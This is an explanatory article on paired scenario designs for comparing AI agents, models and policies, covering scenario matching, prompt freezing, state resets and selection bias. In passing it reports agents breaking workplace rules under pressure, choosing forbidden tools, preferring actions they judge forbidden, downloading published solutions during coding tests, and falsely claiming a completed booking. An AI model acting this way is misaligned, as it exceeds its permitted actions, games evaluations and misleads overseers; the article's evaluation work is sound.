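# Paired scenario designs for comparing AI models and policies

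## What a paired comparison is and what it can answer

A paired scenario design compares AI models, or the instructions and rules that govern them. Evaluators run every candidate through the same set of test situations and analyze how the results differ within each situation. They use this design mostly for AI agents, which are language models that call software tools and take many steps toward a goal, such as processing a refund or repairing a program. Medical researchers used the same statistical idea long before AI agents existed, comparing two treatments on the same patients.

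A paired comparison addresses the problem that a difference between two agents' scores can have several causes. Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 20% of its tests and another in 35%. The second agent may be worse at following the rule, or it may have had harder tests, a differently worded prompt, bad luck in its only run, or stricter scoring. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this an identification problem in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, because the score mixes the effects of the model with those of the software and conventions around it. In one of their examples, a model writes a tool call with a stray comma. A strict parser records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs it and the agent continues, so the same output can lead to failure or success.

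These other causes can have large effects. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites the language model LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice test MMLU under one group's evaluation code and 48.8 under another's, because the two programs used different prompt templates and extracted answers differently. Scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran agents ten times each on 500 coding tasks and found that the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs. The software that connects a model to its tools can matter too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports from a public leaderboard that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one such program and 55.4% with another. That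 gap is about twice the spread among six leading models that all used the same program. Leaderboard entries are not matched runs, however. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared such programs on the same tasks and found gaps of only 0 to 8 points, all but the largest of which were compatible with no difference.

### The terms

A *scenario* is the setting in which a model or agent runs. It consists of a fixed starting situation, a task and a set of scripted events. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for much the same thing and "trial" for one attempt at it. A *trajectory*, also called a transcript, trace or rollout, is the full ordered record of one run in one scenario: messages, tool calls, results and final state. The record includes the final state because an agent's last message may be false. In Anthropic's example, an agent says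 it has booked a flight, but only the database can show whether the reservation exists.

*Policy* has two senses in this literature. In reinforcement learning it means a decision rule. The textbook page *Decision Processes* (artint.info) defines a stationary policy as a function π: S → A, which assigns an action to every state. A language model is a policy in this sense if the rule can give probabilities instead of a fixed action, because the model maps the text so far to a distribution over what to do next. In the other sense, a policy is a written document. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, has a policy for each domain that sets out procedures and restrictions. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes how these rules are copied word for word into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. For a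 comparison, it is useful to define the policy broadly enough to cover both senses, as whatever the experimenter varies to govern how an agent acts, from a trained decision rule to a system prompt or a set of rules around the model.

The *harness* is the software that presents scenarios to the model, runs its tools and records the result. Anthropic splits it into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tests and grades them. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formalizes the agent harness as three procedures: one selects what the model reads, one carries out its responses and updates the state, and one determines when the run ends. A rule that makes an agent continue whenever it stops early is harness code, but it can also be the policy under test. In that case, the experimenter has to say which part of the harness varies and keep the rest the same.

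An *arm* is one of the configurations being compared, such as one model under one policy. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer's line that share training data, methods or ancestry. A large set of models may include only a few families. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from about six lines: three Gemma models, two each from gpt-oss, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, and one Muse model. Models from different companies can also share ancestry. Bjarnason and colleagues used three models in their experiment, and one of them, DeepSWE-preview, is a version of another, Qwen3-32B, with further training for coding.

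The running example is a comparison with 12 scenarios, two policies called A and B, and one model from each of three families. Each model runs once under each policy in each scenario, which gives 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 trajectories in six arms. The binary outcome is whether the agent broke a rule. This needs a check separate from task success, because an agent can complete the task correctly and still break a rule. For example, *τ-bench* mentions an agent that issues a proper return without first getting the confirmation its policy requires.

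Published studies use the same design on a larger scale. Lee and colleagues built 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent cannot fully reach its goal without breaking a rule. They ran each combination of model, task and condition once, then used code to check from the logs and server state whether the agent had touched anything it was required to leave alone.

### Three comparison questions

A model-to-model comparison holds the policy and harness fixed. In the running example, it compares one family's 12 trajectories under policy A with another family's 12 under the same policy. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the question of which model contributes more under a fixed harness from the buyer's question of which complete product performs best. The answer is specific to the policy and harness in use. Models can differ greatly under the same conditions. In *Unfinished-Bench*, when the rule was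 in a company document and the harness pressed the agent to finish, violation rates on identical tasks ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

The reverse design compares two policies on the same model. For gpt-oss-120b, Lee and colleagues found a violation rate of 64.9% without pressure to finish and 89.7% with it, on the same 194 tasks (two variants of each scenario). The policy here is the pressure, which consists of instructions to complete the task and automatic reminders. The same design works when the policies are decision rules. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) compares planning rules for a mobile charger that serves a network of sensors, using 300 stored scenarios. Before the evaluation, the researchers computed a digital fingerprint of each simulated world. In all 250 development runs of their main method, the fingerprint matched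 the baseline's exactly, so a difference in results could come from the planning rule but not from the simulated physics.

A crossed design runs several models under several policies, so it can show whether the effect of a policy depends on the model, which neither simpler comparison can do. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) had two models draft response plans for 200 real security incidents, with and without the organisation's rules in the prompt, running each combination once for a total of 800 trajectories. Adding the rules cut the share of plans with a violation from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These effects, −7 and +51 points, differ by 58 points. Pooling the models gives a rise from 45% to 67%, which matches neither model's result. Testing only one model would have led to opposite advice depending on which one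 was chosen. All the violations concerned actions that needed approval, at a single financial organisation, so the result shows that such reversals happen but gives little evidence of how often.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of result for harnesses. It crossed four harnesses with several models on matched tasks, and the ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model. For this reason, *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of how image-reading models revise their own answers, mainly measures the change within one model on one sample and treats averages across models as descriptive summaries.

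### The quantity and why sharing scenarios helps

Number the scenarios from 1 to n. Let Y(A, i) equal 1 if the agent broke a rule in scenario i under policy A and 0 if it did not, and define Y(B, i) in the same way. The within-scenario difference is

d(i) = Y(B, i) − Y(A, i),

which can be −1, 0 or 1. A paired comparison estimates the mean of these differences over scenarios:

D = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)] / n.

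A positive D means the agent broke rules more often under B. With one run per cell, each d(i) is a rough estimate of the difference between the two probabilities of a violation in that scenario. The running example gives one D for each of the three families, each calculated from 12 pairs, and the crossed question is whether the three values differ.

D also equals the overall violation rate under B minus the overall rate under A, so for a given set of results, pairing changes how much we can trust the estimate but not its value. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with exams. Suppose model A scores 50% on this year's exam and model B scores 60% on last year's. B may be better, or last year's questions may have been easier, and we can't tell which from the scores. If both take the same exam and again score 50% and 60%, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence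 that B is better, because a hard question is hard for both models and its difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the precision gained by sharing scenarios depends on how far the same scenarios are hard for both arms; the variance formulas give the exact gain. If a scenario's difficulty for one arm is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, sharing scenarios adds no precision, although it still prevents one arm from getting an easier set. Sharing scenarios also doesn't remove the randomness in each attempt. An agent that breaks a rule in half of its attempts at a scenario may follow it in the only attempt recorded.

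The same D can support a claim about only the scenarios in the test or a broader claim about similar scenarios that nobody has written down. The broader claim treats the test scenarios as a sample from a larger population, as Miller does. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" across similar questions. The broader claim is more uncertain, and NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

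### Four safeguards

Pairing prevents a difference in scenario difficulty from being mistaken for a difference between arms. Freezing fixes the text that the model reads, byte for byte, before the comparison starts, so later wording changes can't affect the result. Preserved order keeps examples and events in the same sequence across arms, so earlier material can't influence only one arm. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found that an approved look-alike earlier in a queue made all seven models tested more likely to mishandle a later restricted item. Recomputable metrics let another person recalculate each score from the saved trajectories and a stated rule, which guards against differences caused only by scoring.

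None of the four removes the effect of luck within a run. Reducing that effect takes repeated runs and, where the environment is random, giving each arm the same random events.

### Three senses of "reproducible"

Authors use "reproducibility" to mean different things. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) quotes the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, under which a result is reproducible if an independent group gets it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if the group gets it with its own. Studies of commercial models fit neither definition well, because the provider may change the model between the original study and the repeat. Some fields also use the two words in contradictory ways, so it is clearer to describe what the researchers did.

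Repeating a run exactly means getting the same trajectory at every step. A simulation with a simple decision rule can do this, and the charging study found its simulator deterministic in practice. Language models usually cannot repeat a run exactly. Bjarnason and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model always choose its most probable next token, but scores still varied between runs, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests.

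Someone can reproduce a published score without a new run by applying the stated rule to the saved trajectories. Barbieri and colleagues released enough material for outsiders to do this without seeing the private incident data. The rule has to come with the records because analysts can reach different results from the same data. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) describes 29 research teams that analysed one dataset on whether football referees give dark-skinned players more red cards. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

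Reaching the same conclusion with new scenarios is the hardest of the three, and success at the other two does not imply it. Barbieri and colleagues reran their 200 incidents three times, and the violation rate stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. That is good evidence against luck in the runs, but it is no evidence about other incidents, because every run used the same ones. The charging study, by contrast, set aside a sealed bank of 30 scenarios for confirmation. In the running example, the equivalent would be 12 newly written scenarios of the same kinds, run through the same six arms.

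## Building and matching the scenarios

Before writing the first scenario, evaluators need a written list of the kinds of situation they will test. They need it to make twelve new scenarios of the same kinds as the original twelve, and it determines which situations the result applies to. For an agent that handles refunds, the list might include late returns, damaged goods, missing receipts and requests for an exception, with the share of each in real traffic if the company knows it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied agents that recognise a forbidden action and still prefer it. Their list has three domains (code repositories, data and access rights), with four families of situation in each. The families under data are classification, recipient authority, consent and retention.

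A test set always leaves out part of the population it stands for. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a formula for the effect on a comparison. If the test leaves out a share W of the population, then

D(population) = (1 − W) × D(tested) + W × D(left out).

Suppose the agent breaks rules 20 percentage points more often under policy B than under policy A in the tested situations, and the test leaves out 30% of the real ones. B would lead to less rule-breaking overall only if its rate were more than about 47 points lower than A's in the situations left out. If the test leaves out 60%, a difference of just over 13 points is enough.

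Li audited ten benchmarks for tasks such as recommendation and search, and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population they drew on. Li could restore the missing part of one of these seven and compare the models again. One of 15 comparisons reversed, but it didn't reverse under a second metric. So these gaps can change a result, but Li's evidence doesn't suggest that they usually do.

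### Writing and saving the scenarios

A few people can write a dozen scenarios by hand, but evaluators who need hundreds usually turn to a language model. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) did this for *PropensityBench*, a test of whether agents under pressure will use a forbidden tool. They chose a domain, workplace, role and dangerous capability for each scenario, and language models wrote the situation, tools, rules and task. Automatic checks followed every stage. One check treats the lookup tools as links between pieces of information and confirms that the agent can find everything it needs to call the permitted tool. Human reviewers then filtered and revised the results. The pipeline also wrote every message that simulated managers would send to the agent, for a total of 76,362 messages. Because these were written before testing, none are improvised while a model is being tested.

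A model may have an advantage on scenarios it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and then all three models translated all the texts. When a model both wrote the texts and graded the translations, it ranked itself first, and it placed itself higher than the other two models placed it, by 0.26 ranks for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT and 0.55 for Claude. When an independent program graded the translations instead, the gaps shrank to 0.12, 0.24 and 0.09, so writing the test seems to give a smaller advantage than grading it. Models write repetitively in these languages, and the effect may be weaker in English. However, *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally did better on maths and language-understanding tests they had written.

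The simplest precaution is to generate the scenarios with a model from outside the families being compared. Splitting the writing equally among several models spreads the advantage a model gets from scenarios written by its own family, but doesn't remove it. The problem is less serious when comparing two policies on one model, since both arms share whatever advantage the generator gives that model.

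Evaluators should save the finished set of scenarios before any arm runs, whoever wrote them. If a generator runs again for each arm, the arms get different scenarios and the comparison is no longer paired. Saving early also prevents anyone from adjusting a scenario after seeing how a favoured arm handles it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes recording a digital fingerprint of its test set before any model saw it, which is one way to prove the timing.

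The mobile-charging benchmark in *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* stores its 300 "worlds" in full. Each world records the position and starting energy of every sensor, the network layout and the timing of the workload. A random seed would take less space, but it recreates a world only while the generating code and its libraries stay the same. The worlds form 30 families of 10. One family has the standard settings, and each of the others changes one factor, such as the charger's speed or battery size. All the families reuse the same 10 random draws, so world 4 with a slow charger has the same underlying draw as world 4 with a fast one. The researchers confirmed this with a masked byte comparison, which ignores the factor that should differ and checks that every other byte matches.

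### Giving every arm the same start

Two agents given the same saved files can still start from different states, because the harness has to build a working database, file system or machine from those files. If it doesn't reset everything between runs, the second agent starts with whatever the first one left behind.

Work left behind by one run can greatly affect later runs. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents the same requests and hidden tests from two starting points. One was a clean repository. The other contained the work of an earlier agent that had declared the task complete although some tests still failed. On tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, starting with the leftover work lowered success by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, depending on the agent, and changed the agents' ranking. The researchers chose these leftovers deliberately. Accidental ones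 might do less harm or even help, but either way they would affect only the arms that ran later.

How to restore a state depends on the environment. For code, Li and colleagues saved the earlier agent's changes as a patch and applied it to the original version of the repository. For tasks on a whole machine, they replayed the recorded terminal commands in a fresh environment and saved the result, including programs that were still running. They then gave each test run its own copy. *MobileGym* (2026), a phone simulator, keeps its entire state in one structured file, which makes an exact reset much easier.

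The harness can verify the reset by computing a cryptographic hash of the environment, such as SHA-256, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the input changes. In the running example, it would record this hash just before the agent's first action in each of the 72 runs. There should be 12 different hashes, each appearing six times. The hash excludes the policy text, which differs between arms on purpose, and the prompt needs a separate check.

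Some fields change at every restart without affecting the task, so *Davinci-Tool* (2026) converts each state to a standard form and removes timestamps and temporary identifiers before comparing. But a field that is irrelevant in one scenario can matter in another. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, removing the date from the comparison could hide that one arm received a valid return request and the other an expired one. A scripted clock avoids this problem because the date can stay in the hash.

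Evaluators should also test whether the check can detect differences. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) restored five copies of each saved state and compared their hashes. All 144 checks passed, but a check that detects nothing would also pass every time. The researchers therefore made 45 single-field changes across 15 of the states, such as dropping the last message, and the check caught them all. However, a hash covers only what the snapshot contains. If the snapshot omits a background process, the hashes will match whether or not that process is running.

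Scenarios that start identically can still produce different results on different machines. In the charging study, the same code on two computing platforms gave survival rates that differed by 0.0008 on average and by up to 0.016 in a single world. The researchers therefore ran all arms of each comparison on one platform.

### Twin scenarios

Running one scenario under two arms compares different agents in the same situation. Twin scenarios instead test whether one fact in the situation affects what an agent does, by changing only that fact and keeping the agent the same.

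Chen and colleagues gave each scenario a fixed task, a target action and a set of alternatives. They then independently varied whether the rules allow the target action and whether the agent can carry it out.

| Do the rules allow the action? | Can the agent carry it out? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Carry it out |
| No | Yes | Leave it alone |
| Yes | No | Leave it alone for now |
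| No | No | Leave it alone |

The crossing matters because an agent that avoids a forbidden action may be obeying the rule or may have noticed that the action would fail. Only the second row separates these explanations, so Chen and colleagues based their main analysis on it. They gave three models 60 such scenarios and asked each model for a judgement of the action and, separately, for its next action. In all 60, Gemma judged the action forbidden but still gave it a higher probability than the alternatives. Mistral did so in 35 and Qwen in 16.

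Twins are also useful for comparing policies. Suppose that policy B cuts the rate of a forbidden action from 50% to 10%, but also cuts the rate of the same action from 95% to 55% when the rules allow it. The agent now takes the action 40 percentage points less often in both cases and is no better at telling them apart. A test with only forbidden actions would measure just the first drop, and B would look like a large improvement.

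A pair of twins is informative only if they differ in nothing but the fact being tested, and small slips can have large effects. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues renamed a forbidden tool from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" and made similar changes in other scenarios, leaving the tools' functions and the warnings about them unchanged. The rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. If a writer changed a rule and also reworded a tool's name, the name could account for most of the difference in results. The masked comparison from the charging study would catch such a slip, because it hides the one fact that should differ and requires the rest to match exactly.

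The two starting points in *SWE-Residual* are less closely matched. The inherited work changed a median of nine files in the DeepSWE tasks, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes and can't isolate the effect of any one.

### When each model writes its own scenarios

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) instead had the models construct the dilemmas themselves. The study collected 366,120 responses from eight models to find out which values, kinds of evidence and sources they favour. Each prompt named a professional field, a level of severity, a deadline and two competing items, such as security and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature). The model then had to write a concrete dilemma that fitted this description and choose a side.

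Lee has the models write the dilemmas to test whether they can construct a suitable one at all, and to avoid the risk that a human author unintentionally makes one side more sympathetic. The second reason is weaker when the aim is to compare models, because if every model reads the same slanted story, much of the slant cancels out, just as a scenario's difficulty does. Evaluators can also balance the slant. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), a study of conflicts between values, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote a neutral version of each query and others that favoured one value or the other.

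When models write their own dilemmas, differences between the scenarios do not cancel out in the comparison. Lee acknowledges that the models did not all respond to the same dilemmas, and that a model may write dilemmas in which its usual preference looks more justified. Four models ranked universalism first overall and four ranked security first. The second group may give security more weight, or its dilemmas may have involved graver threats. The responses alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and outsiders cannot check the dilemmas because the scenario texts are not public.

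Lee's data suggest that a model's choice depends partly on the story. Each model wrote five dilemmas for the same description, and it made the same choice in all five only 57.4% to 69.2% of the time. When Lee repeated identical prompts weeks later, the choices matched 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. But if random variation were the only cause and were equally likely everywhere, all five answers would agree about 80% of the time even at the lowest repeat rate. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the stories, which also differ from model to model.

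The results still show what each model chooses in the dilemmas it writes. To compare models, Lee recommends adding a set of identical scenarios written in advance. Another solution is to save the self-written dilemmas and have every model answer all of them. Xu and colleagues did this with their translation texts, which let them separate a model's skill at the task from its advantage on its own material. The same precaution applies when comparing two policies on one model, because a policy can change both the dilemmas the model writes and the choices it makes.

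### Variants of one template

Changing the names, amounts or wording in a scenario adds less new evidence than the number of scenarios suggests. *PropensityBench* reports 5,874 scenarios, which are 979 different ones, each under six kinds of pressure. The 300 charging worlds come from 10 random draws, so the researchers based the interval for each setting on 10 worlds and reported the settings separately.

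An agent tends to succeed or fail on all variants of a template together. If the running example's 12 scenarios were made from three templates with four variants each, an agent that misunderstood one template could break the rule in all four of its variants. That single mistake would look like four failures.

Chen and colleagues used 240 scenarios for their main analysis, with 20 variants in each of 12 families. They rightly kept whole families apart, so no variant of a test scenario appeared among the scenarios they used to build their methods. But their 60 test scenarios come from only three families, and their confidence intervals treat each scenario or matched pair as a separate unit. The intervals therefore describe how much results vary among variants of those three families, and give little information about other families. Scenarios in the same family may also respond alike. In a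 check at seven depths of the Mistral model, exactly 20 or 40 of the 60 scenarios showed a particular effect at four of the depths. Whole families responding alike would produce such counts, although the paper does not break them down by family.

*SWE-Residual* has 198 starting states from 111 tasks and averages the results for each task before averaging across tasks. This stops a task with three states from counting three times. Evaluators can do the same for templates if they store a template label with every scenario.

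### Choosing scenarios after seeing results

Running one agent on many scenarios and keeping only those it fails biases the comparison against that agent, even if those scenarios look the most informative. Suppose two identical agents each fail 30% of the time purely by chance. If the first is run on 100 scenarios, it will fail about 30. On those 30, its failure rate is 100%, while the second agent's will be about 30%. This gap comes entirely from how the scenarios were selected.

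Real failures are only partly due to chance, but chance can play a large part. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran 5,694 prompts five times each. For one of the two models tested, 4,923 prompts produced no failures, yet 790 of these failed at least once in a separate set of 150 runs per prompt. Sorting the prompts by the first five runs would have put those 790 in the wrong group.

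Rerunning the first agent on the selected scenarios removes the bias caused by chance in the original run. The comparison is still biased against that agent, because the scenarios were selected for being hard for it, and nobody searched for scenarios that are hard for the second agent.

Using several models to choose what to keep weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. Some benchmark builders keep only the questions that few models in a panel can answer. In Li's example, a panel of four keeps a question if fewer than two models answer it correctly. If exactly one model other than model A answers correctly, the question stays only if A gets it wrong. A's answers can therefore remove questions that A gets right, but never ones that it gets wrong.

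This disadvantage can extend to fresh answers and to related models. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, Li found that panel members were still at a disadvantage when they answered prompts in a different format. When half of the panel came from one model line, other models in that line also did slightly worse, even though they had not voted. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reported a similar pattern in older models, where filtering questions with a model's own pretrained base never improved that model's rank.

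*SWE-Residual* may have a mild version of this problem. Its starting states come from failed attempts by DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models, and two of the five agents it tested are also Qwen and GLM models. It measures each agent's drop from a clean start against that agent's own results on the same tasks, so the selection is a greater concern for the ranking of the agents than for the drop.

Other researchers select scenarios on which models disagree. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 queries and selected those where twelve models' responses differed most, to find gaps in the companies' published rules for their models. The method worked well for this purpose. For 23.9% of queries in a random sample, at least one of five OpenAI models gave a response that graders did not find clearly compliant with OpenAI's rules. The figure was 82.1% for queries on which the OpenAI models disagreed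 strongly. But the higher figure can't be used to estimate how often such responses occur in general. Even the random sample is skewed, because the queries come from a list of values observed in conversations with Claude, as Zhang and colleagues note in a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog.

In a paired comparison, keeping only the scenarios where the arms disagree exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose that only A breaks the rule in 8 of 100 scenarios, only B breaks it in 16, and the two behave alike in the other 76. B's violation rate is then 8 percentage points higher than A's across all 100 scenarios, but 33 points higher across the 24 where they disagree.

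Evaluators who want difficult scenarios do better to screen candidates with models from outside the families under comparison, or to use a measure of difficulty that needs no model. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* used the second method, scoring 1,280 problems on properties such as whether a common shortcut fails and selecting the top tenth before running any model. However, the researchers had chosen the five families of problems using earlier model results, and they note that using new problems does not remove the influence of those results. Their findings hold for those five families but may not hold for others.

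Evaluators sometimes discover only after the runs that a scenario is broken, for example because the order the customer asks about is missing from the database. They can then drop the scenario, provided they drop it for every arm and their reason would be equally valid whichever arm had won.

Evaluators can still learn from one arm's failures if they use those failures to write new scenarios instead of reusing the old ones. The charging study kept its exploratory work separate from its final test in this way. Before generating the 30 sealed worlds, the researchers committed the methods, main outcome and interpretation rules to their repository. They checked by hash that none of the worlds had appeared in earlier work, ran every method once on each world, and changed nothing afterwards. Their method had the highest average survival, but the interval for its lead over the strongest competitor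 included zero, so they reported the difference as unresolved under the rule they had fixed in advance.

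## Freezing prompts and everything else the model reads

Before the comparison starts, evaluators save everything the harness sends to the model, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's messages. They also save the settings and software that turn this text into a response, and use the saved versions throughout, because any of these can change a score. A hash of the environment can confirm that the 72 runs in the running example started from the right 12 states, but it doesn't cover these items.

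| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| System prompt and task text | The exact text, with each policy in its own file |
| Tool descriptions | The name, explanation and parameter format of every tool |
| Chat template | The template, and the full text that it produces |
| Dates and other automatic text | A scripted value to use in place of the real one |
| Simulated-user and judge prompts | The text, and the model and settings behind each |
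| Decoding settings | Temperature, penalties, seed and all defaults |
| Token limit | The limit, and what the harness does when a response reaches it |
| Model snapshot | The exact version and numerical precision |
| Inference engine | Its name, version and options, and the hardware |
| Harness | Its version, with its step and time limits |

The chat template, the code that joins separate messages into one string and marks who wrote each, is easy to overlook. Model families have their own templates, so the same messages reach two families as different strings. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, treats using identical strings and using native templates as two different studies. Using identical strings gives a controlled comparison, while using native templates compares the models as people would deploy them.

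Tool descriptions can also differ between model families, because providers accept different formats. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI limits the characters allowed in a tool's name, while Gemini rejects some ways of describing parameters. Evaluators can write descriptions that every provider accepts, or keep one version per provider and report the differences.

The judge prompt is on the list because its wording can change the score of a finished run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models the same ten questions 20 times under each of two prompts with the same meaning. For several questions, the majority verdict changed with the prompt.

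Evaluators also need to record the settings they leave blank, because the provider fills them in. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three harnesses for coding agents. None of them sends sampling settings, so every run used the provider's defaults.

### How and when to freeze

The right time to freeze is after a pilot and before the comparison. A pilot is a small trial on scenarios that the comparison will not use, and it shows whether the tools work and the token limit is high enough. Freezing before the pilot would lock in mistakes, while freezing after the first real results would let those results influence the wording. The procedure has five steps:

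1. Run the pilot and fix what it shows to be broken.
2. Build the full prompt for every arm in every scenario and save the text.
3. Compute a SHA-256 hash of each file and list the hashes, versions and settings in a manifest.
4. Commit the files and manifest to version control, and lodge the manifest's hash with an outside service that records the date. A commit date alone is weak evidence, because its author can set it.
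5. Have the harness check the hashes before each run and stop if one doesn't match.

Verma recommends writing the manifest before launch because one written afterwards may omit the setting that changed the result. An automatic check should also reject names that can later refer to a different version, such as "main" for the newest copy of a model.

The running example should have 24 different sets of opening messages (12 scenarios under two policies), each used three times, once per family. Applying the chat templates should produce 72 different strings. Within a scenario, the prompts for policies A and B should be identical after the policy text is masked.

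For models behind an API, evaluators can freeze the request but not the provider's software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) recommends saving the provider's name, the model identifier, the date, all parameters and any system fingerprint the service returns. If a service routes requests to several providers, the log should show which provider answered each request and whether the service could retry requests or switch providers.

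Some changes are unavoidable, for example when a provider withdraws a model halfway through or a tool turns out to be broken. The log should record the old and new hashes, the time, the reason, the runs on each side of the change, and whether anyone had already seen results by arm. Evaluators should rerun every arm in the affected scenarios, including arms that seemed to work. Liu and Han had a similar problem when their agents still had web access. In 71% of those early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published solution. They discarded the runs and cut off web access for all arms.

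If a condition can't be equal across arms, a separate check can show how much it matters. Liu and Han ran the OpenCode harness with a shorter time limit than the Claude Code harness on some models. They then reran OpenCode with the longer limit on the hard tasks where some of its runs had timed out. The timeouts disappeared, but the number of solved tasks changed by only one.

### What happens when one setting changes

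The token limit caps the length of a response, counted in words and pieces of words. Verma varied only this limit while running Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 maths problems in the GSM8K test set.

| Token limit | Correct answers | Responses that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The model stayed the same, but an 8-token limit left it no room to work out an answer. Raising the limit made almost no difference once responses had enough room. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven answers, none from wrong to right. The right limit also depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. When Verma had the same model do this, the reasoning used up the whole 256-token limit and accuracy was 8.4%.

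Evaluators are more likely to set a token limit that suits one arm and cuts off another than one that is far too low for every arm. If policy B tells the agent to explain each decision before acting, the same limit may cut off some of B's responses and none of A's. Evaluators can use the pilot to find a limit that almost no response reaches in any arm, and then report how many responses reached it in each arm.

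Liu and Han found a probable case of this. With Qwen3.8-27B on 445 coding tasks, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer than the other two harnesses. In 34 of its runs, the last response hit the limit and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. All but one of those runs failed. Claude Code hit its own limit in 52 runs but prompted the model to continue. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86, which fits this explanation but could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

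The inference engine, the program that runs the model's weights, can also change a score. Pape and colleagues ran five open models on five engines and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts and hardware, and the same values for the decoding settings they controlled. The largest spread was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GSM8K, which scored 78.47% on the reference and 61.87% on the Ollama engine, a difference of 16.60 points. Verma cites this as a spread across five engines, but it includes the reference, and the five engines alone span 16.45 points.

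Most of that gap seems to come from two hidden defaults. Ollama added a start marker to the prompt even when set to leave the text unchanged, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words by default, and turning that off raised the score by 11.67 points. So a saved prompt file does not prove what the model read. On open models, evaluators can check the tokens the engine passed to the model.

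These defaults had less effect on the three Qwen3 models, whose scores on the same test varied by less than 0.4 points across engines. Smaller differences remain even after correcting the defaults, because engines round and order their calculations differently. On GPQA, a science test with 198 questions, turning off one speed optimisation changed a score by 3.54 points, or seven questions. The order of the models matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, and the one reversal involved two models with close scores. A comparison of open models should therefore use one engine for all arms, particularly if the models' scores are close.

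### How much the harness matters

A harness effect is hard to judge without knowing how much results vary between identical runs. Liu and Han measured both, running seven models in three harnesses and then repeating many of the runs exactly. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Repeating a run with the same harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. The model also mattered more than the harness in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests agents on organising scattered information. Its harnesses shifted average scores by less than a point, while the averages of its nine models spanned 27.2 points.

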